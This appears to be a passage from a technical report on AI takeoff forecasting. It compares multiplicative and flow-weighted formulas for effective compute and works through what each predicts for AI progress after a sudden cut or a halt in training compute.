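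Henry Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab tested several algorithms on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. For each algorithm, they measured how much extra compute a model without it would need to do equally well. Layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention, the central operation in modern language models) help at every scale. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that these three gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Drawing on the literature, the team estimated the gain from the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, at 10 to 50 times in large models. Josephson suggests that perhaps 99% of past gains came from algorithms that need large amounts of compute.

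This split between two kinds of algorithm rests on one small model and a reading of the literature. Later in 2025, researchers at MIT FutureTech trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older architecture it replaced, rose from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations they tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale and added up to less than tenfold.

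Nearly all the rest came from the transformer and "Chinchilla" scaling, a rule for training models with more data and fewer parameters than developers had previously used. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the Chinchilla rule makes no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but gives a gain of tenfold or more at the frontier. Smaller improvements also overlapped, so a set of changes whose individual gains multiply to 3.5 times gave only a 1.3-times gain when the researchers applied them together.

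The MIT group then estimated how much efficiency had improved between 2017 and 2025. With the actual growth in training compute, the gain was 21,400-fold, a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held constant at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it was only 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. So roughly half the speed of software progress, measured in doublings, depended on larger training runs. Most of the gain at constant compute came from the transformer.

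These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The group's own training runs used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI notes that the estimates extend to 10²³ FLOP, which is five orders of magnitude larger. The experiments also left out post-training, and the group took its figure for better data from earlier literature. Forethought thinks the study may understate how much the gains depend on scale. The study treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain, but other studies found 7-fold and 20-fold gains that grow with scale.

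Better data could also account for some of the progress. Companies spend billions on it, and Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. One way to improve data is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. After a spending cut, a company could still distill its existing large model into cheaper ones. But distillation doesn't by itself produce a model better than the teacher, so it could raise measured efficiency without advancing the frontier. Generating artificial training data also takes chips.

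### What scale dependence means for software after a cut

If the MIT results hold for future algorithms, the growth law starts from too high a rate. Part of the threefold yearly progress would end as soon as training runs stopped growing, even if researchers could still run as many experiments. Reducing the growth rate in proportion to the two doubling times leaves about 1.8-fold progress per year at constant compute. A tenfold cut with an ε of 0.4 would then reduce it to about 1.3-fold, compared with 1.6-fold in the table above. Epoch AI knows of no model of an intelligence explosion that treats growing training compute as a source of software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links software progress to compute more tightly. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

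In a November 2026 reply, Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates measured progress but argues that the effect is probably small. He illustrates this with a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

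In this example, the correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, compared with almost half for the MIT figures. The MIT correction is larger mainly because the training runs it compares are further apart. They span eight years and a huge increase in compute, so an algorithm invented early has a long time to gain from scale. Davidson thinks AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, when compute has grown only a little. He suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains come from comparisons like the one in his example.

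His argument is sound if companies do measure progress that way, but he is guessing about their methods and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. The argument also applies more to the companies' internal figures than to the public estimates most forecasters use, which often compare models released years apart.

Davidson's correction applies when compute stays constant, so it does not cover a deep cut. A company with a tenth of its training flow may train smaller models, unless it accepts much longer runs, and it would then gain less from new scale-dependent algorithms. In another of his invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design gives a gain of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. If the gain rises steadily between those points on a logarithmic scale, it is 3.1 times at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the same discovery would add about a fifth less to *S* in a run a tenth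 the size. Older algorithms such as the transformer do not cause this problem if the reference year is recent, because the baseline already includes their advantage at each scale.

Finding new algorithms would also be harder, because an idea that helps only in large models looks useless in a small experiment. Davidson had earlier objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that software progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. A tenfold cut would put some of those experiments out of reach. He gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of what remains possible. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on more powerful chips,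 but the algorithms that helped DeepSeek-V3 most work best at scale.

Forethought describes a way *S* could grow faster than the MIT figures suggest. Each level of compute may make a new set of algorithms worth finding, in which case past progress at low compute is a poor guide to progress at high compute. A company whose spending fell after years of growth might then still have many unexplored ideas suited to its current scale. No experiment has tested this, and researchers would still need enough chips to try the ideas out.

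## How the models combine compute and software

Once a takeoff model has a training flow, *T*, and a software efficiency, *S*, for every date, it has to combine them into effective compute, *E*. For a single short training run, effective compute is the FLOP spent times the efficiency of the software. It is less obvious how to add up FLOP from different dates, because each date has different software.

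Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training in 2025, when *S* is 1, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, when *S* is 3. A forecaster could add the FLOP first and multiply the total by the latest efficiency, which gives 6 × 10²⁶ × 3 = 1.8 × 10²⁷. Or the forecaster could multiply each year's FLOP by that year's efficiency and then add, which gives 10²⁶ + 1.5 × 10²⁷ = 1.6 × 10²⁷. The first answer is higher because it multiplies the 2025 FLOP by the 2026 efficiency.

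### Two formulas for effective compute

The first method is the multiplicative formulation:

*E* = *C* × *S*

Cumulative training compute, *C*, is in FLOP, and *S* is in reference-year FLOP per FLOP, so *E* is in reference-year FLOP. The second method is the flow-weighted formulation:

*E* = ∫ *T* × *S* d*t*, summed over all time up to the present

Here *T* is in FLOP per year, so *T* × *S* is in reference-year FLOP per year, and adding it up over time again gives reference-year FLOP. Checking the units therefore can't reveal which formula a model uses. The difference shows up in how *E* changes:

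multiplicative: change in *E* per year = *T* × *S* + *C* × (change in *S* per year)

flow-weighted: change in *E* per year = *T* × *S*

Both formulas count new training at current software efficiency. The multiplicative formula adds a term that revalues every FLOP the company has ever used each time software improves. If the company stopped training but kept improving its methods, *E* would keep rising under the multiplicative formula but stay constant under the flow-weighted one.

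Dividing each change by *E* gives the growth rates:

multiplicative: growth rate of *E* = *T* ÷ *C* + growth rate of *S*

flow-weighted: growth rate of *E* = *T* × *S* ÷ *E*

In the multiplicative formula, software adds its full growth rate to that of *E* no matter how little training the company does. In the flow-weighted formula, better software raises *E* only through the FLOP the company uses to train with it, because *S* multiplies *T*.

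*C* × *S* measures the effective compute a company would get by repeating all its past training with today's software. Revaluing old FLOP is therefore meaningful, even though new methods don't change the weights of a finished model. While training compute doubles every 5.2 months, the company uses as many FLOP in the next 5.2 months as in its whole history, so it can catch up with *C* × *S* fairly soon, as long as spending keeps growing.

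### Steady growth makes them agree

Suppose that *T* has always grown at a continuous rate *a* and *S* at a continuous rate *s*. The running total of any quantity that grows exponentially equals its current value divided by its growth rate. For the training flow, this means

*C* = *T* ÷ *a*, and so *C* × *S* = *T* × *S* ÷ *a*

The product *T* × *S* also grows exponentially, at the rate *a* + *s*, so the same rule gives the flow-weighted total:

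∫ *T* × *S* d*t* = *T* × *S* ÷ (*a* + *s*)

Both versions of *E* are *T* × *S* divided by a constant, so both grow at the rate *a* + *s*. The multiplicative version is always larger by a factor of (*a* + *s*) ÷ *a*, or 1 + *s* ÷ *a*.

If training compute grows fivefold per year and software efficiency threefold, *a* is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, and *s* is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Their sum is 2.71, the natural logarithm of 15. For a company that now trains at 10²⁷ FLOP per year, with today as the reference date, the two formulas give:

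| | Today | One year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training flow, *T* (FLOP per year) | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5× |
| Cumulative training compute, *C* (FLOP) | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 5× |
| Software efficiency, *S* | 1 | 3 | 3× |
| Multiplicative *E* | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 × 10²⁷ | 15× |
| Flow-weighted *E* | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 15× |

The multiplicative figure is about 1.7 times the flow-weighted one on both dates. Sorting today's FLOP by age shows where this factor comes from:

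| When the company spent the FLOP | Share of *C* | Average software efficiency at the time | Share of flow-weighted *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12 months | 80% | 0.69 | 93% |
| 12 to 24 months ago | 16% | 0.23 | 6% |
| 24 to 36 months ago | 3% | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| Earlier | 1% | 0.02 | 0.03% |

The multiplicative formula uses an efficiency of 1 in every row. The correction per FLOP is largest in the oldest rows, but those rows contain very few FLOP. About three fifths of the gap between the two totals comes from the last twelve months, because software improved considerably in that time.

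A constant factor does not change the forecast if the forecaster measures milestones on the same scale. Suppose full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the best model has today. At fifteenfold annual growth, *E* reaches that level in 3.4 years under either formula. If the requirement is instead a fixed number of FLOP from an outside source, such as a comparison with the brain, switching formulas without adjusting the requirement would move the forecast by about ten weeks.

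The proof assumes that growth has always been steady, which is roughly true of the recent past. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* recommends estimating growth at four to five times per year for notable and frontier models, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found about four times per year for notable models from 2010 to 2022. Earlier irregularities hardly matter, because each year of fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in software divides an old year's share of *C* by 5 and its share of the flow-weighted total by 15.

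The factor depends on the two growth rates. With fourfold growth in compute, it would be 1.8 instead of 1.7. With fivefold growth in compute and Ho's guess of tenfold growth in software, it would be 2.4. With twofold growth in compute and threefold growth in software, it would be 2.6. So the two formulas agree while the growth rates don't change, but a model calibrated during rapid growth in compute has the wrong factor once that growth slows.

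### Models that use the current training budget

In its comparison of earlier forecasts, the AI Futures Project describes both the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* as multiplying software efficiency by training compute. "Training compute" can mean all the FLOP used so far, the FLOP used in one year or the FLOP used in a single run, and the models' equations don't all use the same definition.

Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run from three quantities:

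effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

The last two multiply to give the FLOP that a developer can buy for one run with its current budget. Nothing in this formula adds up spending from earlier years. The Full Takeoff Model is therefore multiplicative, but it multiplies software by a current budget and not by a cumulative stock. (The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also lists effective compute as an input to producing goods and to research, next to capital and labour. That is a separate quantity from the model's "biggest training run".)

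The growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. While all three are steady, this formula gives the same growth as the other two. In the worked example above, if a forecaster uses the last twelve months' FLOP as the budget, *E* stays at 80% of *C* × *S*.

The budget formula responds faster than the others when growth changes. In Davidson's simplified calculation, without AI automation, effective compute first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, then slows to about 0.4 when developers can no longer raise the share of the world's chips that goes to the largest run. If this slowdown were abrupt, growth under the budget formula would drop to 0.4 immediately. Under the flow-weighted formula, it would still be 0.48 after one year and 0.43 after two, because the total takes time to adjust to the slower flow. These differences are small,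 but under the budget formula a sudden fall in the budget would immediately lower *E*, as if the developer had lost its best model.

Davidson's model also has no delays in developing and deploying AI, so a training run benefits fully from the software of the current date. Real runs take months. If a run lasted nine months and kept the methods of its first day while *S* tripled each year, valuing it at the software of its last day would overstate its effective compute by a factor of 2.3. As long as runs stay the same length, this factor is another constant that calibration can account for. Davidson uses his judgment to adjust his final estimates for delays. His personal 80th percentile for the length of takeoff is 10 years, compared with 7.6 in the simulations, though the adjustment also reflects other limitations of the model.

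Two other forecasts use a current budget. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment with the price-performance of hardware to estimate the FLOP available for training in a given year. It then adjusts that figure for algorithmic progress and compares the result with the amount needed for transformative AI, which gives a probability for each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* multiplies training compute by an "algorithmic multiplier" and uses the product to predict the length of tasks that AI can complete. Its yearly figures for OpenAI's compute spending come from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates.

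That study also tests whether compute and software multiply. If they do, and if task length is a power of effective compute, then plotting task length against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for every training method. Better software would only shift the line. The researchers checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They fitted 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of family and test. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after they corrected for models that had too many or too few parameters for their training data.

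This is moderate evidence for multiplying the FLOP of a run by the efficiency of the software used in that run. It comes from only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the task lengths from other tests. The uncorrected lines also flatten somewhat at the top. Each model was trained with the software of its own time, so the result is not evidence for applying new software to old FLOP, and the flow-weighted formula fits it equally well.

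The study treats software growth as adjusting instantly to a change in the growth of experiment compute, because compute is growing so fast that half of any adjustment happens within months. According to the study, the adjustment would take slightly longer during a slowdown but should still be fairly quick while inputs keep growing quickly.

### Adding compute at the software of its date

*GATE* keeps two separate accounts of effective compute, and they follow different rules. One is the effective capacity of all installed chips, *Q* × *S*, which the model calls *C*(*t*) (not to be confused with cumulative training compute). It changes according to

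change in capacity per year = capacity × growth rate of *S* − 0.3 × capacity + *I* × *H* × *S*

This is the capacity equation from the discussion of chips above, with both sides multiplied by capacity. Its first term is the capacity that all existing chips gain whenever software improves.

The other account is the size of the largest training run, which determines how many tasks AI can automate:

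change in largest run per year = *D*

*D* is the effective compute allocated to training at that date. The planner takes it out of current capacity, so it equals the training flow multiplied by current software efficiency, *T* × *S*. Summing *D* over time gives the flow-weighted formula, plus the size of the largest run when the simulation began. The equation has no term that revalues earlier training, and it has no depreciation term because weights don't wear out.

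For example, suppose capacity is 10²⁸ FLOP per year, *S* is 1, and the planner gives a tenth of capacity to training. *D* is then 10²⁷ reference-year FLOP per year. If a discovery doubled software efficiency overnight, capacity would double to 2 × 10²⁸ and *D* to 2 × 10²⁷. The largest run would not immediately get bigger, but it would grow twice as fast from then on.

The AI Futures Project's description of *GATE* is right about each addition to the largest run, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, but misleading about the total. If *GATE* calculated capability as *C* × *S*, better software would make existing AI models more capable, which does not happen in *GATE*.

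Epoch AI gives two reasons for adding compute to the largest run continuously instead of modelling separate runs. First, training budgets grow exponentially, so the newest additions make up most of the total and the exact timing of runs hardly matters. Second, developers train models in many overlapping phases. They train a base model, generate synthetic data, apply reinforcement learning, specialise the model for particular tasks and keep updating it, sometimes while customers are using an early version.

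The first reason depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows fifteenfold a year, the last twelve months account for 93% of the flow-weighted total. At fourfold growth they account for 75%, and at twofold growth 50%. This is also why the multiplicative formula works well in normal times, although Epoch AI doesn't use the argument for that purpose.

The second reason doesn't depend on rapid growth. If a developer keeps training the same model, FLOP from different dates accumulate in one set of weights, and each contributes according to the methods used at the time. This is a good argument for the flow-weighted formula in particular, at least until the developer trains a new model from scratch.

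*GATE* makes one more adjustment before it converts effective compute into automated tasks. A model can often do better if it spends more computation on each answer, for instance by generating many solutions and choosing the best. *GATE* represents this by multiplying the largest run by an inference factor:

capability = largest run × *ι*^(1/*m*)

Here *ι* (iota) is how many times more inference compute a developer can usefully spend on a task, and *m* is how many orders of magnitude of inference replace one order of magnitude of training. Epoch AI puts *m* between 1 and 2. If *ι* is 100 and *m* is 2, a training run of 10³⁰ effective FLOP gives the same capability as one of 10³¹. *GATE* sets *ι* at its maximum, so the factor is constant and doesn't change the growth rate. The factor is also limited, because combining all known techniques rarely replaces more than a few orders of magnitude.

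### Models of AI labour

Some models of AI research use a formula that looks like *C* × *S* but doesn't revalue the past. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calculates the amount of AI labour available for research as

*L* = *C* × *A*

In this formula, *C* is the compute devoted to AI's self-improvement, and *A* is how efficiently AI uses it. Multiplying *C* by the latest efficiency is correct here, as it is in GATE's capacity account, because the chips are running AI researchers now.

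The paper then puts *L* into a law of software progress like the one in the previous section. It points out that the result describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent.

Tadepalli's version of effective compute is the same kind of product, measured in human researchers. His model also includes capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do, but this depends only on the general level of AI technology. The model has no variable for training compute, and Tadepalli states that it can't show when a shortage of training or experiment compute would hold back progress. A forecaster could use it to study a loss of the chips that run AI researchers, but not a cut in training.

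In these takeoff models, the term "effective compute" can easily mislead. A company that gives up nine tenths of its chips immediately loses nine tenths of its AI labour, and any formula should reflect that. But the best model it has already trained stays as capable as before.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is the clearest case of the multiplicative formulation. It calculates effective compute by multiplying training compute by current software efficiency. Training compute is a cumulative stock that grows with each year's training.

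The formula doesn't quite match the takeoff model's own definition of effective compute, which is the training compute that today's methods would need to produce AI models as good as the best ones at a given date. The formula raises *E* as soon as a company discovers a better training method, but by the definition, the discovery shouldn't raise *E* until the company has used it to train a better model.

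During steady growth, the model's calibration cancels this difference. The developers first simulate past progress with human researchers only, which gives an effective compute for each AI model's release date. They match those values to METR's measurements of the length of tasks each model could complete. They then extend the relationship to the task length they expect an automated coder to need, which gives the effective compute required. If the formula makes every past value 1.7 times too high, the requirement is also 1.7 times too high, and the predicted date doesn't change.

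The multiplicative formula is also simpler to calculate. If a user supplies the path of training compute, the model only has to simulate software efficiency and multiply the two. The flow-weighted formula also needs a differential equation for *E*, which the computer must solve together with the one for *S* because *E* affects research and research affects *S*.

The simplification matters more in the AI Futures Model than it would in a model where most progress comes from hardware. When software drives most of the growth in effective compute, the term that revalues old FLOP accounts for most of that growth.

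The table sorts the takeoff models by the compute they multiply or add up. The last column gives the effect of a discovery that doubles software efficiency overnight, before anyone has trained a new AI model.

| Model and quantity | Compute term | Formulation | Effect of doubling *S* overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, effective compute | All training FLOP so far | Multiplicative | Doubles |
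| Full Takeoff Model, largest training run | FLOP bought with the current budget | Current budget × software | Doubles |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, effective FLOP | FLOP available in the year | Current budget × software | Doubles |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, effective compute | Yearly training FLOP | Current budget × software | Doubles |
| *GATE*, largest training run | Training FLOP, added as the developer spends them | Flow-weighted | No change |
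| *GATE*, effective capacity | Installed chips | Capacity × software | Doubles |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI labour | Compute running AI researchers | Capacity × software | Doubles |
| Tadepalli, effective compute | Compute running AI researchers | Capacity × software | Doubles |

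## What each formulation predicts after a sudden cut

Suppose a company's training flow, *T*, has grown fivefold per year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, and has reached 10²⁷ FLOP per year. *T* then falls tenfold overnight, to 10²⁶, and stays there. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a related, deliberate cut that would cap capabilities research at 15% of an AI company's compute.

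In this example, software efficiency triples every year both before and after the cut. A company with fewer chips for experiments would make slower software progress, but holding the rate constant isolates the formula's effect on the forecast. The assumption is most realistic for a company that moves its training chips to experiments.

The two formulas give different values of *E* for the same AI model, so a fair comparison uses the change in *E* from its level just before the cut. At that point, *S* is 1, *C* is 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the flow-weighted total is 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

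### Entering a cut in the multiplicative formula

The flow-weighted formula contains *T*, so a forecaster only has to enter the lower number. The multiplicative formula, *C* × *S*, contains only the stock, which does not change immediately after the cut, so the forecaster has to decide what a tenfold cut in the flow means for *C*.

One option is to shrink *C* tenfold, to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and add new training at the reduced rate. *E* then falls tenfold overnight. Davidson's gap between 20% and full automation is four tenfold increases in effective compute. If each increase adds the same share of tasks, as in *GATE*, each is worth 20 percentage points. If the company's AI could automate 60% of tasks before the cut, it could automate only 40% immediately after.

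The cut could not cause such a loss. The company has fewer FLOP to spend from now on, but it still has the weights that its earlier FLOP produced, so it can run its best model, use it for research and train it further. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues point out in *The longest training run* (2022) that a developer can stop a training run, save the weights and the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them), and resume on different hardware. Shrinking *C* amounts to assuming that the company deletes its models and starts again from a tenth of its past training, which should make the cut look more damaging than it is.

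Formulas based on the current budget, such as Davidson's, produce the same overnight loss without any decision by the forecaster. *E* then grows only as fast as software and takes 2.1 years to return to its old level. Taken literally, the formula in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that an existing AI model would fail at tasks it completed the day before. However, the paper is about slower growth in compute, and its formula has this problem only if compute falls.

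The other option is to keep *C* at 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and let it grow by 10²⁶ per year. In this version, the company keeps everything it has trained, and the stock is counted correctly. After one year, *C* is 7.2 × 10²⁶ and *S* is 3, so *E* is 2.2 × 10²⁷, or 3.5 times its level before the cut.

Most of that growth comes from crediting old training with later software improvements. The company used 86% of the 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the cut, and the formula triples the value of that compute even though the company did that training without the new methods.

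Before the cut, the company could have reached *C* × *S* in about five months by repeating its past training with current software. At a tenth of the former flow, this takes 6.2 years, so the formula immediately counts years of training the company hasn't done. Keeping *C* therefore makes the cut look less damaging than it is.

Some software does improve models that are already trained, so part of this credit may be deserved. But even new training may benefit less than the flow-weighted formula implies. In a case they added in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues multiply all of a run's FLOP, including FLOP from chips added later, by the software efficiency at the run's starting date. They do this because the training recipe may be more or less fixed once a run begins. If the company spent three years on a single run with the recipe it had on the day of the cut, its flow-weighted total would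 rise 1.8-fold, compared with 7.4-fold if it kept updating the recipe.

### The growth rate after the cut

Let *g* be the growth rate of *E* in the flow-weighted formula:

*g* = *T* × *S* ÷ *E*

When one quantity is a ratio of two others, its growth rate is the difference between theirs. *E* grows at the rate *g* by definition. If *h* is the growth rate of *T* × *S*, then

growth rate of *g* = *h* − *g*

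Multiplying both sides by *g* gives the change in *g* per year:

*g*′ = *g* × (*h* − *g*)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows to the largest size its environment can support. Here *g* moves towards *h* from either side, so progress speeds up if new effective training grows faster than the total and slows down if it grows more slowly.

Before the cut, *T* × *S* grew at a continuous rate of 2.71, or fifteenfold per year, and *g* had long since matched it. The cut divides *T* by ten and leaves *S* and *E* unchanged, so *g* immediately drops to 0.27. At that rate, *E* would grow by 31% in a year. After the cut, *T* is constant, so *h* equals the growth rate of software, 1.10. Since *g* is below *h*, it rises toward *h*, reaching half of it after one year and 90% after three. It can't return to 2.71 unless *T* starts growing again or software progress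 accelerates.

Solving the equation gives the size of *E* itself, with *t* in years since the cut and *g*₀ for the growth rate immediately after it:

*E* ÷ *E* before the cut = 1 + (*g*₀ ÷ *h*) × (3ᵗ − 1) = 1 + 0.2465 × (3ᵗ − 1)

The company's total recovers because better software makes each later year's training count for more. The flow-weighted total is 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the day of the cut, and the company then uses 10²⁶ FLOP a year. That yearly compute is worth 1.8 × 10²⁶ reference-year FLOP in the first year, 5.5 × 10²⁶ in the second and 1.6 × 10²⁷ in the third. The first year's training therefore adds about half of the total at the cut, and the second year's adds more than that whole total.

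Progress therefore almost stops at first and then resumes. Before the cut, *E* doubled about every three months. After the cut, the first doubling takes about 18 months, the second 10 and the third 9. Later doubling times approach 7.6 months, the doubling time of software efficiency.

If *T* fell only by half, *g* would drop to 1.35, still above *h*, and then keep falling towards 1.10. The plunge and recovery occur only if *T* is cut by a factor greater than the ratio of the old growth rate to the new *h*, which is about 2.5 in this example.

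### The predictions compared

The table shows *E* as a multiple of its level just before the cut. The values are this report's own calculations from the formulas, not results from runs of the published takeoff models. The last row uses the current budget and holds *T* constant after the cut.

| Treatment | Just after the cut | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut, either formula | 1 | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |
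| Multiplicative, *C* kept | 1 | 3.5 | 12 | 40 |
| Flow-weighted | 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Multiplicative, *C* shrunk tenfold | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 16 |
| Current budget × software | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

All the treatments predict that progress would be much slower after a tenfold cut than with no cut, but they disagree about how much progress remains. After three years, the formula that keeps *C* gives 5.4 times as much effective compute as the flow-weighted formula. Its total is 40 times the level at the time of the cut. FLOP spent before the cut account for 27 of that 40, because the formula multiplies them by the 27-fold gain in software efficiency since then. FLOP spent after the cut account for the other 13.

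The differences look smaller when converted into tasks, but they are still important. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI automate another 20 percentage points of tasks, AI that could automate 60% of tasks on the day of the cut could automate 77% three years later under the flow-weighted formula, 84% with *C* shrunk and 92% with *C* kept. Without a cut, it would reach 100% in 1.7 years.

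How long a given gain takes also depends on the treatment. Without a cut, *E* grows tenfold in about ten months. After the cut, the same gain takes 1.9 years if the forecaster keeps *C*, 2.7 years if they shrink it, and 3.3 years under the flow-weighted formula.

Shrinking *C* therefore produces a tenfold gain sooner than the flow-weighted formula does, even though it first removes nine tenths of the company's effective compute. With *C* shrunk, *E* returns to its old level after about 14 months and overtakes the flow-weighted version after about 1.7 years, when both are 2.3 times the level before the cut. The criticism that shrinking *C* exaggerates the slowdown is correct only until then. Afterward, shrinking *C* understates the slowdown, which keeping *C* does from the beginning.

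The growth rates explain the crossing. This table expresses the growth rate at each moment as the factor by which *E* would grow in a year if that rate continued:

| Treatment | Before the cut | Just after | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, *C* kept | 15 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Flow-weighted | 15 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Multiplicative, *C* shrunk tenfold | 15 | 15 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

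If *C* shrinks by the same factor as *T*, the contribution of new training to multiplicative growth, *T* ÷ *C*, does not change. After the sudden loss, *E* therefore starts growing again at the full fifteenfold rate. That rate falls over time as the stock *C* grows, but it stays above the flow-weighted rate because every software improvement still raises the value of the whole stock.

Shrinking *C* thus causes two errors in *E*. Deleting old training makes *E* too low, and applying new software to the remaining FLOP makes it too high. The first error matters less as new training accumulates, but the second matters more because it also affects the FLOP used after the cut. In three years the company uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The flow-weighted formula converts this to 2.4 × 10²⁷ reference-year FLOP, since the company used much of it before the latest software existed. The multiplicative formula applies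 the latest efficiency to all of it, which gives 8.1 × 10²⁷.

Davidson's current-budget formula has less of this second problem. It ignores all earlier training, including what the company has done since the cut, so it has no old FLOP to revalue. Its *E* starts at a tenth of the old level and always stays below the flow-weighted *E*, ending up at about 40% of it in the long run. Davidson's formula therefore exaggerates the slowdown throughout.

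With *C* kept, *g* falls from 2.71 to 1.26 on the day of the cut and hardly changes afterwards, so this formulation predicts that losing 90% of training compute makes progress a little less than half as fast. The flow-weighted formula gives a tenfold slowdown on the first day, which shrinks to a factor of about 2.7 after three years. Applying the initial rate to the whole period would greatly underestimate the company's progress, while applying the later rate would miss the near standstill of the first year.

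### Faster and slower software

How far the predictions differ depends on how fast software improves, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The next table keeps the fivefold growth of *T* before the tenfold cut and changes only the software rate, which is again the same before and after the cut.

| Software efficiency, growth per year | *E* after 3 years, *C* kept | *E* after 3 years, flow-weighted | When shrunk *C* overtakes flow-weighted |
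|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 | 3.3 | 2.3 years |
| 3× | 40 | 7.4 | 1.7 years |
| 10× | 1,500 | 170 | 1.0 year |

Keeping *C* gives 3.6 times the flow-weighted figure after three years if software efficiency doubles each year, and almost nine times if it grows tenfold each year. If Ho's guess of tenfold growth is right, the choice of formula matters more than it would at the measured rates near threefold a year. The flow-weighted company also does much better with tenfold growth. It still trains with only a tenth of its former FLOP, but after one year each FLOP is worth ten of the old ones, so its yearly effective training returns to its level before the cut.

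The rate of software progress would also change how large the initial shock appears. If *C* is kept, *g* falls to 47% of its former value when software triples each year, and to 63% when it grows tenfold. The multiplicative formula leaves software's contribution to growth unchanged, so a forecaster who attributes more past progress to software will predict less harm from losing training compute. Under the flow-weighted formula, a tenfold cut divides the growth rate by ten on the first day, regardless of the mix of software and hardware progress.

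### What happens with no training at all

The difference between the formulas becomes clearest as the cut gets deeper. The table returns to threefold software growth and shows *E* one year after cuts of different sizes:

| Training flow left | Multiplicative, *C* kept | Flow-weighted | Multiplicative, *C* shrunk by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| A tenth | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
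| A hundredth | 3.0 | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If *C* is kept, a company that loses 99% of its training flow does nearly as well as one that loses 90%. Even a complete halt makes little further difference. *C* then stays constant while *S* continues to triple every year, so *E* also triples every year. After three years without any training, the company would have 27 times as much effective compute as on the day it stopped, compared with 40 times if it had kept a tenth of its training flow.

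During the halt, the flow-weighted formula keeps *E* constant. This is correct for the company's best model, whose weights don't change. Shrinking *C* instead reduces *E* to zero, which wrongly implies that the company had never trained anything.

Using the wrong formula could seriously mislead a government that halted training to keep AI below some level of capability. Suppose that level is a hundred times the effective compute of today's best model. The multiplicative formula predicts that the company will reach it after 4.2 years without training anything. A government that believed this might conclude that a halt keeps AI below that level for only a few years, or that it also has to stop all software research. Under the flow-weighted formula, the company never reaches that level while the halt lasts.

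Better software still brings some benefits after training stops. *GATE* distinguishes the range of tasks that AI can do, which training expands, from the number of AI workers that the available chips can run. If an economy in *GATE* stopped training but maintained its chips, better software would let it run more and more AI workers, but they could do only the tasks that AI could already do when training stopped. Under the multiplicative formula, the range of tasks would grow too.

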